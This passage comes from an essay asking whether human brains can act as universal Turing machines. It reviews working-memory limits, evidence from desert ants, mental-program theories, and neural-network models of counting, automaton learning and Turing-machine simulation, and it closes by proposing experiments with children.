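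People are also slow and make mistakes, which is why Turing mentioned discipline. At five seconds per move, a person running the 15-state machine would need about four and a half hours just to cross the 3,200 squares that can encode one state letter.

### What the brain can hold without paper

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller observed that people can repeat back about seven unrelated items. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is nearer four when people can't rehearse the items or group them into larger units. The sorting machine's configuration on BBBAAA consists of six letters and a state, so most people would struggle to remember it, and they would have to update it thirty times.

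Lecture slides from the Collège de France (2006) give 357 × 456 as a problem that is hard for brains and easy for computers. The usual method produces 2,142, then 17,850, then 142,800, and adds them to get 162,792. Someone working without paper has to remember the first two results, nine digits in all, while calculating the third. With paper, most people who learned this method at school can use it to finish the problem.

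Nested sentences cause similar trouble. Most readers lose track of "The nurse the doctor the patient thanked trained left", although it follows the same rule as "The nurse the doctor trained left". The reader has to match three nouns with three verbs, much as a machine checks for equal numbers of As and Bs.

Practice can extend these limits for particular material. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported that a student raised his span from seven digits to 79 in about 230 hours of practice, largely by treating groups of digits as running times. His span for letters stayed at about six, because he had learned a better way to encode digits and his general memory had not grown.

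Long-term memory holds far more than working memory, but it works poorly as a Turing machine's tape. The machine may overwrite the same square thousands of times, and people tend to confuse the latest value of something with earlier ones. A brain without paper is therefore like a computer with very little working memory. The brain's rules may still be sufficient for universality, since a person given more paper can use it without learning anything new.

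### The case for innate symbolic memory

Turing thought that the brain gets most of its organisation from education. He had compared the infant cortex to an unorganised machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he suggested that a child's mind might contain "so little mechanism" that programmers could easily imitate it and then educate the result.

Charles Gallistel and Adam King argued in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009) that brains must come with more than this. Their examples include desert ants, which wander in search of food and then head straight home. If an ant walks 30 metres east and 40 metres north, its nest is 50 metres away in a direction it has never walked. To find the way back, the ant needs something like two running totals, one for each direction, and must add every new stretch to them.

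There are far too many possible routes for an ant to store a separate response for each. Gallistel and King conclude that brains can write a value to memory and later read it back for use in a calculation. They doubt that changes in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, can provide this kind of memory, and suspect that it lies in molecules inside the neurons.

*The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* calls Gallistel and King's reasoning about ants a convincing argument that the brain is Turing-complete. The ants support a weaker conclusion, because a device can have a readable and writable memory and still run only one program, as a car's mileage counter does. Nobody can give an ant a description of a different calculation and have it carry that out. Gallistel and King make it plausible that evolution supplied something like a tape, but a universal machine must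 also run some of what is on the tape as a program.

### Children as programmers

In *The Child as Hacker* (2020), Joshua Rule, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Piantadosi compare learning to programming. They see much of a child's knowledge as being like code, which the child keeps revising to make it more accurate, faster, simpler or more widely useful. For example, many children first add 2 and 5 by counting out two objects, then five, then all seven, which takes 14 counts. Later they start from the larger number and count "six, seven", which takes two. The answer is the same, so the child has improved the procedure and not just memorised a result.

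This could explain how people acquire programs. But a child who writes programs must already have a language to write them in and some way to run them. If that language is Turing-complete from the start, the child already has a universal machine and learns only how to use it.

Very little would have to be innate. In later work, Piantadosi has used combinatory logic, a system with two rules, as a model of how a mind could build its concepts:

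K x y → x

S x y z → x z (y z)

The first rule keeps *x* and discards *y*. The second applies *x* to *z* and *y* to *z*, then applies the first result to the second result. For instance, S K K a becomes K a (K a), which becomes a, so the program S K K returns its input unchanged. Longer combinations of S and K can express every computable function.

So we can't tell from the complexity of a universal machine whether it is innate or learned. Genes could easily specify two rules, or the 178 bits of the 15-state table, and a child with a good teacher could easily learn that much.

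In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues propose that humans have several internal languages, for domains such as mathematics, music and shapes. Each has a small set of symbols that people combine into "mental programs", and the researchers suggest that this ability sets humans apart from other species. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* examines one such language, for sequences made from two sounds. Its programs can join sounds, repeat a group and call other programs. The sequence AABBAABB, for example, is described as a group of two As and then two Bs, played twice.

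A language like this can explain why regular sequences are easy to remember, but by itself it is probably not Turing-complete. If programs fix every number of repetitions in advance and never call themselves, they always halt. We could predict this for any program, so the language fails Nozaki's test.

### Following new instructions

In 2010 Michael Cole and colleagues studied how people carry out tasks they have only just been told about. The researchers made 64 tasks by combining four questions about words, such as whether something is sweet, with four ways of comparing the answers and four finger responses. One task might be to press with the left index finger if the answer is the same for both words. The participants practised four of the tasks and could then usually perform new combinations correctly from the instructions alone.

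*Reasoning with programs in replay* describes a test that looks more like programming. On the first day, participants learned which pictures could follow one another, such as a newspaper, a spaceship, a piano and a key. On the second day, they learned that each picture stood for an operation on a cartoon face, which had a round or spiky shape, a crown or a fedora, and hands or feet. The newspaper meant "swap the hat", while other pictures stood for branches. In each trial, they got a starting picture and a face, and had to run an unfamiliar sequence of operations in their heads.

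These tasks give the best evidence so far that people can treat a description as a program, because nobody could have learned a separate response for each new combination. But the tasks require far less than a universal machine can do. The participants had already learned all the parts, just as Xu and colleagues' transformer had learned every kind of step before it was given a new program. The tasks also need very little memory, because there are only eight possible faces.

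Both experiments also tested people who could already follow instructions, so the results would probably have been the same whether that ability was innate or learned through years of talking, playing games and going to school.

### Chaining slow steps

*The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) outlines how neurons might carry out a program. At each step, many neurons work in parallel to choose one operation. The operation changes what the brain perceives or remembers, and the next choice starts from that new state.

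Psychologists call this kind of model a production system. A production is a rule with a condition and an action, such as "if the count has reached the target, stop". Every 50 milliseconds, the computer model in *Covert-attention shifting superseded* compares all its productions with the contents of memory and applies those that match. Zylberberg and colleagues wanted to know how neurons could do something similar.

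In their theory, each production has a group of neurons whose activity builds up gradually, and the first group to reach a threshold suppresses the others. This also limits the effect of noise. Each step ends in a definite choice, so small errors don't accumulate from step to step as they would in a long calculation with continuously varying quantities.

Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues (2013), in *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations*, simulated a network that counts from 2 to 6. It has two variables, Count and End. To store a value, the network briefly strengthens the synapses between the neurons for a variable and those for a number. These connections fade within a few hundred milliseconds, so the network has to keep renewing them. One cycle consists of five productions:

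| Production | Effect in the first cycle |
| --- | --- |
| PrepareNext | Reads Count, which is 2, and activates the link "2 → 3" |
| IncrementCount | Silences the number neurons, lets the link activate 3, and ties Count to 3 |
| ClearNext | Switches the link off |
| RetrieveEnd | Reads End, which is 6, and so renews its connection |
| CheckEqual | Compares Count with End |

If the two values differ, the cycle starts again. If they match, a sixth production halts the network. Counting from 2 to 6 takes four cycles and the halt, or 21 productions. Zylberberg and colleagues expect each step to take roughly 100 to 250 milliseconds, so the whole count would take between two and five seconds. Most adults can do it faster, possibly because practice turns counting into a single ready-made operation. The researchers suggest this happens when older children learn to count in threes.

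A second simulated network rearranged coloured blocks into a required order. In both cases the researchers set the connections by hand and left how a brain might learn them to future work. They didn't prove any theorem about what such networks can compute. The wiring fixes the order of the productions, so the counter can use different starting and final numbers but can't read and run a different program. Neurons could execute one procedure this way, but a universal machine would need more productions to interpret other procedures.

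### Learning a table from examples

*Computation with Sequences of Assemblies in a Model of the Brain* (Dabagia, Papadimitriou and Vempala, 2023) does include learning. Its model brain consists of areas of *n* neurons with random connections. At each moment, the only neurons that fire in an area are the *k* that receive the most input. Learning is Hebbian, as in a DN, and each update strengthens a synapse by a fraction β. Repeated experiences therefore create assemblies, which are groups of neurons that fire together and stand for one thing.

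To teach the model a finite automaton, the experimenter activates the assemblies for a state and a symbol. A third assembly forms in response and represents that pair, and the experimenter then activates the assembly for the next state. After enough repetitions, activating the original state and symbol also activates the next state. This is very close to how a DN learns, with an assembly in place of each hidden neuron. In both cases, the teacher has to reveal the states.

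In one simulation, the model learned an automaton that recognises multiples of three by tracking the remainder as it adds up the digits. For 30471 the remainders are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 0, and the automaton accepts the number because the last remainder is 0. The full table has 33 transitions, and the researchers presented each one 15 times to a network with 5,000 neurons per area.

They then prove that the model can simulate any Turing machine. As in Siegelmann and Sontag's network, the tape is split into two halves, each stored as a chain of assemblies that runs through three brain areas in rotation. To remove the first symbol of a half, the model activates the next assembly in the chain. To add a symbol, it forms a new assembly and links it to the one that is currently first.

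However, the theorem requires every area to have at least 2*T*² neurons for a computation of *T* steps. It therefore shows that the family of such brains is Turing-complete, but for a brain of fixed size it guarantees computation only up to some number of steps.

The guarantee doesn't reach any real brain. If *p* is the probability that one neuron connects to another, the theorem also requires

√(ln *n* / *kp*) ≤ β ≤ ln(*n* / 2*kT*) / (72 (ln *n*)²)

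Synapses must change fast enough to store a symbol but slowly enough not to disturb other symbols. Even with *p* = 1 and a computation of a single step, no value of β meets both conditions unless each area has more than about 230 billion neurons, and a whole human brain has only about 86 billion.

The true requirements are probably much lower. The network still worked in the simulation with multiples of three, where β was 0.1, more than 100 times the limit in the corresponding theorem for finite automata. But Dabagia and colleagues simulated only sequences and finite automata. Nobody has shown in simulation that the neural tape works at a realistic size.

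The model learns only the transition table of this Turing machine. The researchers specified which areas connect to which and designed the inhibitory neurons that make the areas of the tape take turns. In effect, their model combines an innate tape of the kind Gallistel and King argue for with a table learned from experience.

Dabagia and colleagues also point out that the network doesn't need a neural tape if it can use something like a stack of index cards. It then only has to learn a finite automaton that also writes and moves. With 15 presentations for each entry in its transition table, the 15-state universal machine would take about 450 in total. This version, which amounts to a person working with paper, is far more plausible as an account of people.

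### Telling ten machines apart

*Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence* (Isomura, 2024) describes a network that learns by watching, without a teacher setting its states. Some of its neurons represent the state of a Turing machine, and the synapses of others store the tape. A chemical signal determines whether a stored bit flips. Isomura proves that networks of this type minimise the same mathematical quantity as a certain form of statistical inference, so their activity can be read as a series of guesses about a hidden machine in the environment.

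In the main simulation, the environment contained ten machines, each with ten states and randomly chosen rules. One machine ran at a time, and the environment switched between them at random intervals. The network received patterns produced by the current machine's states, and had to work out which machine was running and what its rules were. After 100,000 time steps, it had stored all ten sets of rules and could recognise which machine was active and predict its next state. It did this reliably in 20 simulations with different settings.

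The network had only 200 entries to learn. Each of the ten machines has 20, one giving the next state for each combination of ten states and two possible memory values. If the machines and entries came up equally often, each entry appeared about 500 times. Isomura also gave the network two important pieces of information in advance: how states produce sensory patterns, and when the machines write to their memory. Biermann's program, by contrast, was given the exact moves but had to infer the states from them.

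Each machine had a memory of only ten bits, so all of them were finite automata in the strict sense. Isomura argues for universality separately, with a construction that gives the network two memories, one for the rules of various machines and one for data. The network becomes a different machine when it reads a different set of rules from the first memory.

This separates program from data, and it comes closer to Turing's idea than the counting network does. But the stored rules have a fixed format, so a machine with more states than the format allows won't fit. To run machines of every size, the network would have to store the table of a small universal machine and have a long enough tape. The simulation didn't test this, and it didn't give the network a written description of an eleventh machine to run. The network learned something like Weng's grand table, which holds the rules for several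 tasks and switches among them.

Isomura also simulated evolution, which might supply what learning can't. Over 40 generations of 100 agents, natural selection found the gene that let a network add binary numbers. The gene had eight bits, each of which switched one term of the memory-writing rule on or off. That allows only 256 possible genes, and the simulation's 4,000 agents were enough to try each one several times. Because Isomura chose the terms, the experiment illustrates how selection could pick a suitable rule from a short list, but not how evolution could produce the list.

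### Separating learning from an innate capacity

People learn part of what lets them act as a universal machine when they have paper, because nobody is born knowing how to read a table or write a digit. It is still an open question whether learning these skills creates a general ability to run programs or only lets people use one they already have.

Verbal instruction can't be the whole explanation, since a child must be able to follow some instructions before anyone can teach by giving them. That initial ability must be innate or come from imitation, reward or some other kind of learning. Even if it is innate, the brain may still have to learn to act as a universal machine, because following one simple command at a time takes much less than running any program.

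A useful experiment would give children picture cards instead of writing and let them lay out cards as an external memory, so that the results depended less on reading and working memory. Each child would receive the rules of an unfamiliar machine, with loops and branches, and carry them out without correction. If young children failed and older ones succeeded, even with more states and longer runs than they had ever practised, the ability would have appeared during childhood, but it might have matured without being learned.

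Researchers could separate the effects of experience and age by comparing children born just before and just after the school entry cut-off. The children are almost the same age, but one group has had an extra year of teaching. A large difference between the groups would point to learning, though school might also improve attention or confidence with unfamiliar tasks.

A more informative experiment would vary what the children learn. One group could practise several fixed procedures, such as sorting cards and adding with counters, while another practised following many different sets of rules. If the first group could then follow new rules as well as the second, the training probably drew on a capacity the children already had. If the first group could follow only the procedures it had practised, while the second could run machines unlike any in its training, that would be good evidence that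 the second group had acquired something close to a universal table.

Brain recordings could add to this, because a universal machine, unlike a DN, runs a new program without changing its table. If a trained person's first correct run of a new program depended on temporary activity in the same circuits, without lasting changes to the synapses that carry out the rules, that would suggest a fixed interpreter. Recordings from before the training would also be needed to tell whether the interpreter was learned, because an innate one would look the same afterwards.
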